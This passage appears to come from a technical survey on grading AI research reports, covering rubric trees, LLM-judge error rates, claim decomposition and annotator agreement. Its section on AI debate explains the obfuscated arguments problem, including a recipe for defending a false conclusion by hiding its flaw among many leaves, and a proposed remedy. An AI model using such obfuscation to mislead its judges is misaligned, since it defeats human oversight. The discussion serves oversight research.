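This formula gives each criterion a fixed weight that depends on its position in the tree. In a full case with 310 links, each of the ten links from the root counts for 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of the breadth score. A link in the second step counts for 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48%, and one in the third step counts for 0.064%. The ten links at the top therefore account for 60% of the breadth score, while the 250 at the bottom account for only 16%, even though they take up most of the judge's work.

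Depth gives more weight to the directions a report develops best. The formula first sorts the children's depth scores from highest to lowest, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on up to *d*ₙ, and combines them as

*R* = (*d*₁ + *ρd*₂ + *ρ*²*d*₃ + … + *ρ*ⁿ⁻¹*d*ₙ) ÷ (1 + *ρ* + *ρ*² + … + *ρ*ⁿ⁻¹), with *ρ* = 0.50,

so each child counts half as much as the one ranked above it. The depth of a node is then

*D*(*v*) = *αx*(*v*) + (1 − *α*) × *R* × [*η* + (1 − *η*)*x*(*v*)], with *α* = 0.25 and *η* = 0.75.

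The first term gives credit for the link itself. The bracket equals 1 if the report covers that link and 0.75 if it doesn't, so knowledge beyond a gap still counts, but for less. The same sorted average over the ten directions gives the depth of the whole report. Overall coverage is √(breadth × depth), which pulls the score towards the lower of the two.

### Reports with equal coverage and different scores

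Take a small invented tree that starts from electric buses and has three directions: batteries, charging and air pollution. Each direction has two subjects below it, so there are nine links. Three reports each cover three of the nine:

- The survey mentions all three directions and goes no further.
- The battery study covers batteries and both subjects below them, cobalt mining and recycling, but neither of the other directions.
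- The scattered report covers cobalt mining, recycling and one subject under charging, but none of the links that connect them to electric buses.

For the survey, each direction has a breadth of 0.6 and a depth of 0.25, so the averages are also 0.6 and 0.25. In the battery study, one direction scores 1 on both measures and the other two score 0. That makes breadth 1/3 and depth 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.571.

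The scattered report has breadths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.2. The depth of its battery direction is 0.75 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Under charging, the two children score 1 and 0, so *R* = 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.667 and depth is 0.75 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.375. The depth of the whole report is (0.5625 + 0.5 × 0.375) ÷ 1.75 = 0.429.

| Report | Flat coverage | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
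| Survey | 33% | 60% | 25% | 39% |
| Battery study | 33% | 33% | 57% | 44% |
| Scattered | 33% | 20% | 43% | 29% |

A city deciding whether to buy buses would probably prefer the survey, but the battery study gets the highest overall score, partly because the tree is so small. In a full case with ten directions, a report that covers one entire direction meets 31 criteria and scores 22% overall. A report that also meets 31 criteria, but covers all ten top links and 21 links spread evenly below them, scores 53%.

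Scoring breadth and depth separately can show what changes when a system searches differently. With its own web search, Qwen3.8 Max scored 31.1% on breadth and 44.1% on depth. In a research framework that the benchmark's builders supplied, it scored 46.6% and 50.4%, so most of the gain was in breadth. Claude Opus 5 led on both measures and scored 57.0% overall. Its lead narrowed on a small sample when a different model built the tests.

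The four parameters are chosen rather than derived from the data. Huang, Yan and colleagues varied each one and found that the rankings of 16 systems hardly changed. The lowest Spearman correlation with the original ranking was 0.976. They also found that their scores matched expert opinion better than flat coverage did.

### When one missing step blocks the rest

The links in *HiEviDR-Bench* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) do represent support. Each of its 2,000 questions comes with a reference graph, in effect the claim graph of a reference answer, that leads from pieces of evidence through intermediate claims to one conclusion. A language model built each graph from 10 to 25 passages and images, and human annotators checked the final set. The graphs are small, averaging 5 to 8 nodes for easy questions and 9 to 17 for hard ones.

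A report can earn 20 points for each of five things: its general quality, its use of the reference evidence, its citations, its intermediate claims and its final answer. The last three have gates:

- To get any points for citations, the report must cite relevant evidence from the graph.
- To get points for claims, the cited evidence must adequately support them.
- To get points for the answer, every required claim must have support.

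Failing a gate also sets all later scores to zero. If the reference graph for the bus question required a claim about charging, a report without one would score zero for its answer, even if it made the right recommendation for good reasons.

Only 3.8% to 11.5% of reports passed the answer gate, depending on the system. The system with the best average total, Grok 4.5 in its deep research setting, got 19.0 out of 20 for general quality on the Wikipedia questions, but only 5.4 for claims and 2.9 for the answer. Sun, Liu and colleagues conclude that current systems write fluent reports without properly building up from evidence to claims. That is plausible, but the pass rate could also be low because some systems, which searched 30 million Wikipedia passages, supported claims with good evidence that wasn't in the graph.

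*DRBench Pro* penalizes gaps far less. A direction whose connecting link is missing but whose lower links are all covered gets a depth score of 0.56, where a strict gate would give 0. Huang, Yan and colleagues argue that complete-path checks can't measure how far a partly covered chain extends. But a gate makes sense when the missing step is essential to the argument, like the yearly saving in the bus report's cost calculation.

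### Splitting and filtering generated criteria

Automatically written criteria can make a judge less accurate. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o pick the better of two answers to difficult questions from the JudgeBench benchmark. They used 350 pairs of answers covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o picked correctly 55.6% of the time without criteria, but only 42.9% of the time with criteria that a model had written from the question alone, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

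Shen and colleagues blame generic criteria that add noise. Ties may also have contributed, because two answers that meet the same vague criteria get equal scores and the judge has no basis for choosing between them.

Their remedy, recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), starts with eight sample answers to the question. A model reads them and proposes criteria, and then a loop begins:

1. If more than two of the sample answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
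2. A filter removes any criterion that favours the answers of a weak model over those of a strong one, since it probably points in the wrong direction.
3. Another filter removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
4. The loop stops once the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

For the bus question, "discusses costs" would probably apply to every sample answer, so the model might split it into purchase price, running costs and battery replacement. On JudgeBench, the average number of criteria grew from 7.4 to about 20. The finished rubric is a weighted list because the method uses the hierarchy to find criteria, not to score answers.

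More criteria help only if they add something new. Suppose that there are *m* criteria, each a little better than guessing, and that every pair has the same correlation *r* between their errors. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance of a wrong verdict, and it falls exponentially with

*m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

The set is equivalent to roughly this many independent criteria. If *r* is 0.2, seven criteria are equivalent to 3.2 independent ones and 20 are equivalent to 4.2, and the equivalent number never exceeds five, however many criteria are added. The best version of RRD therefore estimates the correlations from unlabelled answers and adjusts the weights so that overlapping criteria don't count the same quality several times. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria, the weights are proportional to Σ^(−1/2) times a vector of ones.

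The table shows accuracy on JudgeBench for two judges.

| Criteria | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| RRD with equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| RRD with weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 64.8% |

Most of GPT-4o's recovery in accuracy came from seeing sample answers, before any splitting or filtering. With Llama, sample answers only brought accuracy back to about where it was without criteria, and the improvement beyond that came from RRD. Both judges showed Llama's pattern on a second, larger benchmark of human preferences, where GPT-4o went from 67.1% without criteria to 73.7% with the best version of RRD.

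The source of the sample answers also mattered. The best version of RRD scored 73.3% when half the answers came from GPT-4o and half from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 62.3% when all of them came from GPT-4o. Many mathematics and coding questions have a correct answer, which the model may have copied from Gemini's solutions into the criteria. Research reports have no such answer to copy, so the gain could be smaller for them.

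Other generated criteria have needed heavy pruning too. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) adapted RRD's prompt for writing criteria, without its loop, to 1,000 conversations between Brazilian users and chatbots. The model saw three strong answers to each request and wrote 12,920 criteria. Filters then removed 34.9% of them, which were criteria that all 16 chatbots passed, that all 16 failed, that the two best failed while the worst passed, or on which the judge changed its verdict when it repeated the grading.

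Some of those criteria were useless only for ranking. If every report on buses gives the purchase price, that item can't help rank them, but a buyer still needs it. A rubric that keeps only the criteria on which answers differ works well for choosing between two reports but poorly for measuring how complete either one is.

### Approaches the tree's author did not foresee

The two reports on Japan's elderly consumers illustrated the main objection to a fixed tree, and it applies to the bus tree too. Suppose a report advises the city to lease its buses for a yearly fee that includes the batteries, so it has no reason to discuss purchase price or battery replacement. If it covers the other four items, a judge who applies the tree above literally will give it 62.5%, which is less than the 70.8% given to the report that forgot about the batteries.

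One response from benchmark builders is to choose a task with a definite target. Starace and colleagues chose replicating a research paper, and wrote each tree with one of the paper's original authors. These authors also clarified vague passages in notes given to the AI systems with the paper, so a system wouldn't lose points for guessing wrong about an ambiguous detail. This works for replication, but there is no original author to consult about a city's transport policy. Even for replication, Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other versions of their trees would be "no less valid".

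*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) leaves more room for different methods. AI systems have an hour to reproduce one figure removed from a paper. A model writes the criteria for each task without seeing the figure, so they focus on the paper's claim and not on details such as axis ranges. It is told to reward a faithful smaller experiment when the full one wouldn't fit in the time. The judge sees the figure, scores five broad dimensions and averages them. Broad dimensions make it easier to accept an unexpected method, but they also leave more to the judge's taste, which detailed rubrics are supposed to limit.

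The protection in *HiEviDR-Bench* is narrower. Its check for irrelevant material doesn't penalize evidence whose wording is similar enough to the question, even if that evidence isn't in the graph. But this check is worth only 5 of the 100 points, and good evidence from outside the graph still earns no points on the measures of evidence found and cited. The partial credit in *DRBench Pro* also has limits, since it helps a report that skips a link in the tree but not one that takes a direction outside it.

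RRD learns from the sample answers, so it can pick up approaches that its author wouldn't have thought of, as long as one of the eight samples uses them. Its filter for misdirected criteria assumes that the stronger model gives the better answer. Shen and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail where people prefer caution or brevity, and they recommend turning off or replacing the filter in such cases.

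Rewording the items can also help. If "purchase price" becomes "the cost of obtaining the buses" and "battery replacement" becomes "who pays for new batteries, and how much", the leasing report can pass both. The judge then has to work out whether the yearly fee covers the batteries, which takes more judgment than looking for a price.

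## How errors at single nodes add up in the final grade

A judge gives a verdict on each node, whether the tree comes from the report or from a rubric, and some of those verdicts will be wrong. If we assume error rates for the verdicts, we can calculate how the errors affect the grade. The rates below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

### Real differences shrink in an average

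Suppose that the grade is the share of claims the judge accepts. Let *s* be the true share of supported claims, *a* the chance that the judge accepts a supported claim, and *u* the chance that it accepts an unsupported one. The accepted claims include supported claims that the judge rightly accepts and unsupported ones that it wrongly accepts, so on average

observed score = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *u*.

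Suppose a judge accepts *a* = 95% of true claims and *u* = 20% of the rest. On average, a report with a true share of 0.60 then scores 0.57 + 0.08 = 0.65, and one with a true share of 0.90 scores 0.855 + 0.02 = 0.875. The gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.225 because the formula multiplies every gap by *a* − *u*, here 0.75. The weaker report scores too high and the stronger one too low. The score is right on average only when the true share is *u* ÷ (1 − *a* + *u*) = 0.80.

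Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same formula for the share of answers that a judge marks correct. They also solve it for the true share, *s* = (observed score − *u*) ÷ (*a* − *u*), which turns 0.65 back into 0.60. To estimate *a* and *u*, people have to label a sample by hand. In one of their examples, a confidence interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 labelled items.

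The correction restores the gap but enlarges random errors by the same factor, so it doesn't make two reports easier to tell apart. It can also mislead if the judge's error rates differ between the reports, a risk that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out for comparisons between AI systems. Suppose one report has a true share of 0.60 but is so fluent that the judge accepts 40% of its unsupported claims, giving it a score of 0.73. A plainer report with a true share of 0.70 scores 0.725 when the judge accepts the usual 20%. Correcting both with the usual rates gives 0.71 and 0.70, so the worse report still scores higher.

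Real judges can make far more errors in one direction than the other. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, which raised the average score by almost half an item. Zhu expects more errors with realistic rubrics, because the answers in this test repeated the checklist's sentences.

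### Errors that occur together

The formula gives an average over many gradings, and a single grading will differ from it by chance. A verdict that the judge gives with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for a supported claim and 0.16 for an unsupported one. If a report has 40 leaves, 24 of them supported, and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of its grade is

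√(24 × 0.0475 + 16 × 0.16) ÷ 40 = 0.048, or about 0.05.

But a judge that misreads one source may misjudge every leaf that cites it, and a lenient judge may be lenient throughout. If the deviations of any two verdicts from their expected values have correlation *r*, the variance over *n* leaves grows by a factor of about 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. With 40 leaves and *r* = 0.2, the factor is 8.8 and the standard deviation rises to about 0.14.

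Correlated errors make rankings less reliable. If the reports that score 0.65 and 0.875 on average had 40 leaves each, the weaker one would almost never come out ahead with independent errors, but it would about one time in ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each report. Adding more leaves would hardly help with correlated errors, just as adding overlapping criteria hardly helps. With 400 leaves, the error in a report's grade would fall to 0.015 if the leaf errors were independent, but would stay above 0.13 if they were correlated.

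Zhu measured a correlation of 0.063 between errors within the same answer. The number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72, compared with 0.47 if the errors had been independent. Even a correlation that small would give a standard deviation of about 0.09 over 40 leaves. Some of the clustering came from a few difficult checklist items, since five of the 130 accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

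Running the same judge again does little to reduce error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates that ten ratings of an item by one model are equivalent to only one to two independent ratings. Adding other models helps a little more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

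A grader also can't detect the problem by checking whether the verdicts are consistent with one another. In Zhu's experiment, a standard measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. A grader needs at least some correct labels to measure accuracy.

### Conclusions that need every node

Suppose a conclusion depends on ten nodes and the judge is right about each one 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the judge gets all ten right 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. The strict rule, which rejects a conclusion when any node below it fails, would therefore reject a sound argument about 65% of the time.

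The same rule is good at catching unsound arguments. If one of the ten nodes is unsound, the conclusion passes only when the judge wrongly accepts that node and rightly accepts the other nine, which happens 4% of the time. But the rule also rejects 65% of sound arguments, which limits its usefulness. The judge would need to be right about each node 99% of the time to get all ten verdicts right 90% of the time.

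Correlated errors do less harm here because they leave more arguments with no errors. With a correlation of 0.2, the share of error-free arguments rises from 35% to about 57% under a common statistical model (the beta-binomial).

Allowing the judge to be unsure also helps. *CREDENCE* (2026), a system for splitting claims, rejects a claim if the evidence refutes any part of it, marks it uncertain if any part is uncertain, and otherwise accepts it. Using rumours from Twitter, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that abstaining on a sub-claim did much less damage to the verdict on the whole claim than a confident wrong verdict on that sub-claim.

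### How finely to split a claim

A judge that marks only the false B2 wrong gives the bus report 92%. If B2 becomes five nodes, its weight rises from 8% to 29% and the grade depends on how the split is made:

- The five nodes might be that an electric bus costs less to fuel, that it costs less to maintain, that the comparison is with a diesel bus, that the saving recurs every year, and that it comes to $30,000. Only the last is false, so the grade rises to 16 out of 17, or 94%.
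- The five nodes might be separate savings on fuel, oil, brakes, engine parts and labour, each twice the true amount. All five are false, so the grade falls to 12 out of 17, or 71%.

The report makes the same mistake in both cases. A writer who knows the rule can exploit this, and *Core* (2024) shows that measures of this kind often give high scores to obvious or repetitive text. It remedies this by selecting the informative sub-claims before scoring. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding sub-claims that the original sentence doesn't support, which removes invented claims but not trivial ones.

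Weights like those in a rubric tree would stop the split from raising B2's influence, but they don't help under the strict rule. Under that rule, if a judge is right about B2 as a whole 90% of the time, it must be right about each of five independent pieces 98% of the time to do equally well.

*The Warrant Gap* (2026) concludes that neither very fine nor very coarse splitting is ideal.

### Omissions never enter the formula

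Precision depends only on the claims a report makes. The bus report makes no claim about replacing the batteries, so even a perfect judge would give it the same grade whether or not the city will have to replace them. Leaving out a claim can also raise the grade, as deleting the false B2 would increase the share of correct nodes from 92% to 100%.

More accurate verdicts on individual claims can't reveal what an answer omits. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, explains that answer-side decomposition doesn't list omissions, and experiments have found the expected failures on incomplete answers. Reference-side decomposition can detect an omission only if somebody included the missing point in the reference list.

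### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A long argument can be wrong even when the judge can't fault any single step. This problem is best known from AI debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to check directly. Two systems defend opposing answers and break disputed claims into smaller ones until a human can judge one. Researchers hoped the judge would need to follow only one branch, because the honest side would point to the flaw.

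Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tried this with human debaters and judges on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find, even when the honest debater knew the conclusion was false. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A simplified example of theirs concerns RSA-2048, a huge number known not to be prime. Someone arguing that it is prime can claim that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number.

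They also give a general recipe for defending a false conclusion F. The person arguing for F chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. They can then split each claim in a similar way with a new statement, and exactly one of the resulting claims will still be false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves. A judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one, and if a perfect judge graded every leaf, the average grade would be 99.9%.

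Honest long arguments can look much like dishonest ones, so distrusting all long arguments would not solve the problem. Two honest trees for the physics problems had about 30 nodes each, with less than half the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the leaves.

A grader who checks every leaf is better placed to find a flaw than a judge who follows one branch. But with the acceptance rates of 95% and 20% used earlier, the grader would wrongly reject about 51 of the 1,023 true leaves and would accept the false one a fifth of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that an argument is trustworthy only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it. The bus report is small enough for such a search, but a report with several hundred claims may not be.

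### The reply from prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules that don't require anyone to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and labels its probability too high, too low or about right. The process repeats on that sub-claim until a human judges the last one. The prover's reward grows with the estimator's error, but only if the prover chose the right direction.

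Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate will be off by about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

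An honest prover can win only if it can answer every sub-claim correctly and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most *ε*, the main claim's answer changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*, where *ρ* is a fairly small number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims has a *ρ* of 10, because changing any one of them overturns it.

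The difference grows with depth. Training needs on the order of *ρ*ᵈ debates over *d* rounds to get a useful signal. For three rounds, that means 64 debates when *ρ* is 4 and 1,000 when *ρ* is 10. Without stability, the estimator can still defeat false arguments, but some true ones will also lose. The estimator also needs somewhat more computation than the prover, and the guarantee covers average rewards, not every question. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which introduced an error into its main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrects the error.

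There is little practical evidence so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models under these rules on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in their main experiment, and the prover barely changed its behaviour. They don't think this refutes the theory, and they didn't test arguments with hidden flaws.

Prover-estimator debate is a way to train AI systems, and it can't grade a finished report without a prover to defend the report. But a grader can use its idea of stability by asking how many nodes would have to be wrong to change the conclusion.

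### What splitting gains

The main argument for splitting claims is that smaller questions are easier to answer. In an example from *CREDENCE*, a model had to check a medical claim with three parts. Strong evidence for two parts obscured the third, which was decisive and concerned the direction of an effect on nerve cells. The model reached the correct verdict once it checked each part separately.

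How much splitting a claim helps depends on the checker and the evidence. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier work in which splitting helped weak checkers more than strong ones. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised checkers, while using two to four times as much compute. Akhter and colleagues found a significant gain only when each sub-claim came with its own matching evidence. When every sub-claim came with all the evidence, splitting didn't help and often made the verdicts worse.

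Splitting the report into claims also shows where the errors are. If the grader rejects B2, the city knows which figure to recheck, which it couldn't learn from a holistic grade of 70%.

The judge can make quite a few mistakes and still be useful for choosing which claims a person should recheck. If a report has 40 leaves, 36 of them supported, and the judge accepts 95% of supported leaves and 20% of unsupported ones, it would reject about five leaves on average, and about three of those would be unsupported. A person could recheck those five instead of all 40, and would miss about one unsupported claim.

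## Tests of whether the extracted tree matches the report

Grading a report through its claim tree only makes sense if the tree matches the report. If the software drops a condition or puts evidence under the wrong claim, the judge may penalise the author for the software's mistake. Researchers have tested claim extraction much more thoroughly than claim linking.

### Rebuilding known trees

Sun and colleagues tested whole trees. Their writing system plans each report as a tree before writing it, so every report comes with the tree behind it. They chose 100 of these reports with trees of different depths and widths, extracted a tree from the text of each, and compared it with the original. They compared the number of nodes, the average depth and the average number of children (width). For two values *a* and *b*, the similarity is

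1 − |*a* − *b*| ÷ max(*a*, *b*),

which is the same as dividing the smaller value by the larger.

| Nodes in the original tree | Similarity in number of nodes | Similarity in depth | Similarity in width | Average number of nodes extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 37 |
| 25 to 49 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 49 |
| 50 or more | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 48 |
| All 100 trees | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.76 | |

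Extracted trees tend to be larger when the original trees are larger (Spearman correlation 0.48), but their average size levels off at about 48 nodes. Reports written from the largest original trees had 32,000 to 50,000 words, compared with 11,000 to 17,000 for the middle group, yet the trees extracted from both groups were about the same size.

Small trees had far too many nodes after extraction. This could affect grades, because the score for information density depends partly on the number of nodes. If a tree of 20 nodes had 37 after extraction and the share of evidence stayed the same, the report would gain 24 points for information density and 2.4 points overall.

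The similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, and Sun and colleagues don't give one. In the middle group, an extractor that ignored the report and always returned 49 nodes would score about 0.76 for number of nodes if the true sizes were evenly spread, almost as good as the actual 0.78. A fixed guess can also do well on depth, since guessing 3 when the true average is 3.5 gives 0.86.

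More seriously, these measures compare only size and shape. Suppose an extractor swapped two leaves of the bus tree, the asthma admissions (A3) and the depot's grid connection (C3). A good grid connection would then appear as evidence of better health, but all three similarities would still be 1. They would also be 1 if all 13 claims were replaced with claims from a report about trams.

The test may also be too easy, because the extraction method deliberately reverses the method that wrote the reports. A human author might open with the conclusion, leave a reason unstated or use one table in three arguments, so extraction from human reports probably works less well. On the other hand, the original tree is the writing system's plan, and a report can make claims that weren't in it. Some reports from the smallest trees ran to 9,100 words and almost certainly contained more than 24 claims, so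 some of the extra nodes the extractor found may be real claims.

### How much the splitting method matters

Individual claims are easier to test, because a person can compare each one with the sentence it came from. The 2024 experiment by Wanner and colleagues used biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models. The average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, depending on the splitting method.

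Most of that range is due to one method, which split sentences with a grammar parser and then used a language model to clean up the pieces. It turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil", and 14% of its claims had no support in the original sentence. Results from the methods that only prompted a language model varied much less, from 33.0% to 35.3%. A bad way of splitting sentences can also change a ranking. GPT-4's biographies ranked first under every other method but third under the parser-based one, behind those of ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B.

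Biographies are easy to split because most of their sentences state plain facts about one person. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) tested claim extraction on medical advice, which is full of conditions and suggestions. They collected 300 questions from an online forum where doctors reply, and had a language model expand the doctors' answers. They compared their own method, MedScore, with FActScore's original prompt and with VeriScore, which aims to extract only verifiable claims. They also tried filtering MedScore's claims with Core. Two annotators checked the claims from three answers by hand.

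| Method | Claims per answer | Claims checked by hand | Valid claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 75 | 14 (19%) |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 39 | 28 (72%) |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| MedScore with Core | 8.2 | 26 | 19 (73%) |

The most common faults in FActScore's claims were being impossible to check (21 claims), making no sense out of context (21) and repeating other claims (18). VeriScore made few errors but missed a lot. It extracted no claims from 44 of the 300 answers, although the researchers assume that every answer contained at least one.

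Three answers are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the researchers developed MedScore on this dataset. But the choice of method clearly affected the grades for the full set. The same answers, checked against medical literature, scored 45% with FActScore's claims, 63% with MedScore's and 65% with VeriScore's.

Newer splitters can do considerably better. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking veterinary answers, made mistakes in splitting only 11 of 120 randomly chosen passages. Most of these mistakes were small changes in meaning or incomplete splits, and none involved invented or missing claims. When the researchers corrected the faulty splits by hand and ran the checker again, the scores of the affected passages changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged across all 120.

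### Three errors in one sentence

Extracting claims from one sentence in the medical data produced all three classic errors. The patient was told that if the tests were rare or uncommon, "they" might recommend a specialist who knew more about such tests. GPT-4o-mini, using FActScore's prompt, extracted the claims "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist".

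- Lost context: a checker who sees only the last claim can't tell who "they" are.
- Dropped qualifier: the recommendation applied only if the tests were unusual, but the extracted claim has no such condition.
- Invented implication: the answer never said that the tests were rare. It only considered the possibility.

These errors can raise or lower a grade. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues found that vague or incomplete claims resemble passages in many documents, so a checker tends to accept them. An invented claim such as "The tests are rare" is more likely to fail, because no medical textbook can confirm it. In the bus report, the extractor might turn "If diesel prices stay the same, an electric bus saves $30,000 a year" into "Diesel prices will stay the same", and the judge would then mark down the report for a forecast it never made.

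### Scoring the split itself

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, turned the quality of a split into three automatic scores:

- Completeness is the probability, estimated by a trained model, that the sub-claims together cover everything in the original claim.
- Correctness is the share of sub-claims that the original claim supports.
- Semantic entropy measures how little the sub-claims overlap. A model groups overlapping sub-claims, and the score is −Σ *P* log *P*, where *P* is the share of sub-claims in each group.

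Four distinct sub-claims have an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If two of the four overlap, the entropy falls to 1.04, and a splitter that returns the original claim unchanged scores 0. High entropy means little without the scores for completeness and correctness. A small Llama model had the highest entropy in the comparison, 2.62, but its completeness was 24% and only 11% of its sub-claims were correct. The much larger Qwen3-32B scored about 95% on both, and a small model that Huang trained for the task reached 94% for completeness and 99% for correctness.

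The scoring model got 99% of its test examples right, but these examples were artificial. Huang built them from Wikipedia summaries, deleting sub-claims to make incomplete splits and inserting sub-claims from elsewhere in the same summary to make incorrect ones. Rejecting a sub-claim about something else is probably much easier than noticing that a relevant one has lost a condition. On MultiNLI, a standard test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the scoring model got 72%, while the best existing model got 94%. The claims used to compare splitters also averaged only 1.5 sub-claims, so many of them hardly needed splitting.

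A correctness score also misses some bad splits. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of splitting "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists". The original sentence supports both pieces, but neither piece links his birth to that year.

People don't always agree on what counts as a good split either. Three of the researchers judged splits of 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced them. They agreed closely on whether sub-claims repeated each other (kappa 0.9), but less on whether the sub-claims were complete and whether they kept the original meaning (kappa 0.5).

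### Is the splitter or the checker to blame?

A system can give a wrong verdict because of an error in the split, the search for evidence or the final judgment. When Magomere and colleagues examined their system's wrong verdicts, they found that the splitter had sometimes left a compound claim whole, and the checker had accepted it on evidence for only one part. In other cases the checker relied on outdated evidence, or the supposedly correct answer was debatable. They give examples of each problem but don't report how often each occurred.

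*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) separates four stages of fact-checking: finding passages, deciding what to search for, choosing which passages the judge reads, and reaching a verdict. When the evidence was easy to find, the remaining errors came after the search. In one case, about whose contributions a holiday honours, the system found the exact sentence it needed and still gave the wrong answer. But splitting text into claims isn't one of the four stages, so this analysis can't show how many wrong verdicts began with a bad split.

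*The Warrant Gap* distinguishes extraction errors that a later check can fix from those it can't. If the extraction picks out the right facts but combines them wrongly, a checker can reject the combination. If it picks out the wrong person or property, the passage needed for the check is missing, and no later check of the extracted material can recover it. The paper also found that forcing claims into a fixed template of who, what, when, where, why and how lowered accuracy. On short claims, ordinary splitting into atomic claims recovered most of the loss, so the template was the main cause.

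None of these analyses measures what share of errors comes from splitting. *VetScore*'s figure of 0.006 comes closest to showing how much splitting errors affect a score, but it applies to passages of veterinary advice and doesn't cover links.

### How well people agree on links

Trained readers' judgments define the correct links in a real report, so the first check is whether those readers agree. In the earlier example of students' peer reviews, annotators' corrected agreement on support links was 0.49, which is fairly typical.

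In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), three specialists in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments as support, attack or neither. They gave the same label 76.6% of the time, but kappa between annotators ranged from only 0.30 to 0.54. Their task was easier than drawing a tree because they didn't have to find the pairs in a long text.

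Agreement was somewhat higher in *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a collection of brochures in Switzerland's national languages. Annotators marked the type of each relation and the statement it pointed to, and their overall Krippendorff's alpha was 0.62. Agreement between individual pairs of annotators ranged from 0.30 to 0.83 on relations, so a tree could depend heavily on who drew it. French and German annotators agreed with each other about as well as annotators working in the same language did. The researchers attribute this to the brochures making their arguments explicit. Many research reports are less explicit.

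People may also agree that two things are connected but disagree on how. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), annotators marked claims in scientific papers and then described the relation between the subject and object of each claim. Agreement (alpha) was 0.80 on whether a sentence was a claim but only 0.46 on the relation. For the claim that a type of information "complements well with" a representation, one annotator chose "is suited for", another "is comparable to" and the third "other". These relations are within a single claim, but someone labelling a support link has to make a similar choice.

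Annotators sometimes agree on links at least as well as on claims. In *Swiss4Arg*, agreement between pairs of annotators averaged 0.58 for the parts of an argument and 0.62 for the relations between them.

Disagreement between people also limits what a test of a model can show. If two trained readers would draw different trees for the same report, a model's tree that closely matches one will score lower against the other.

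### How well models find links

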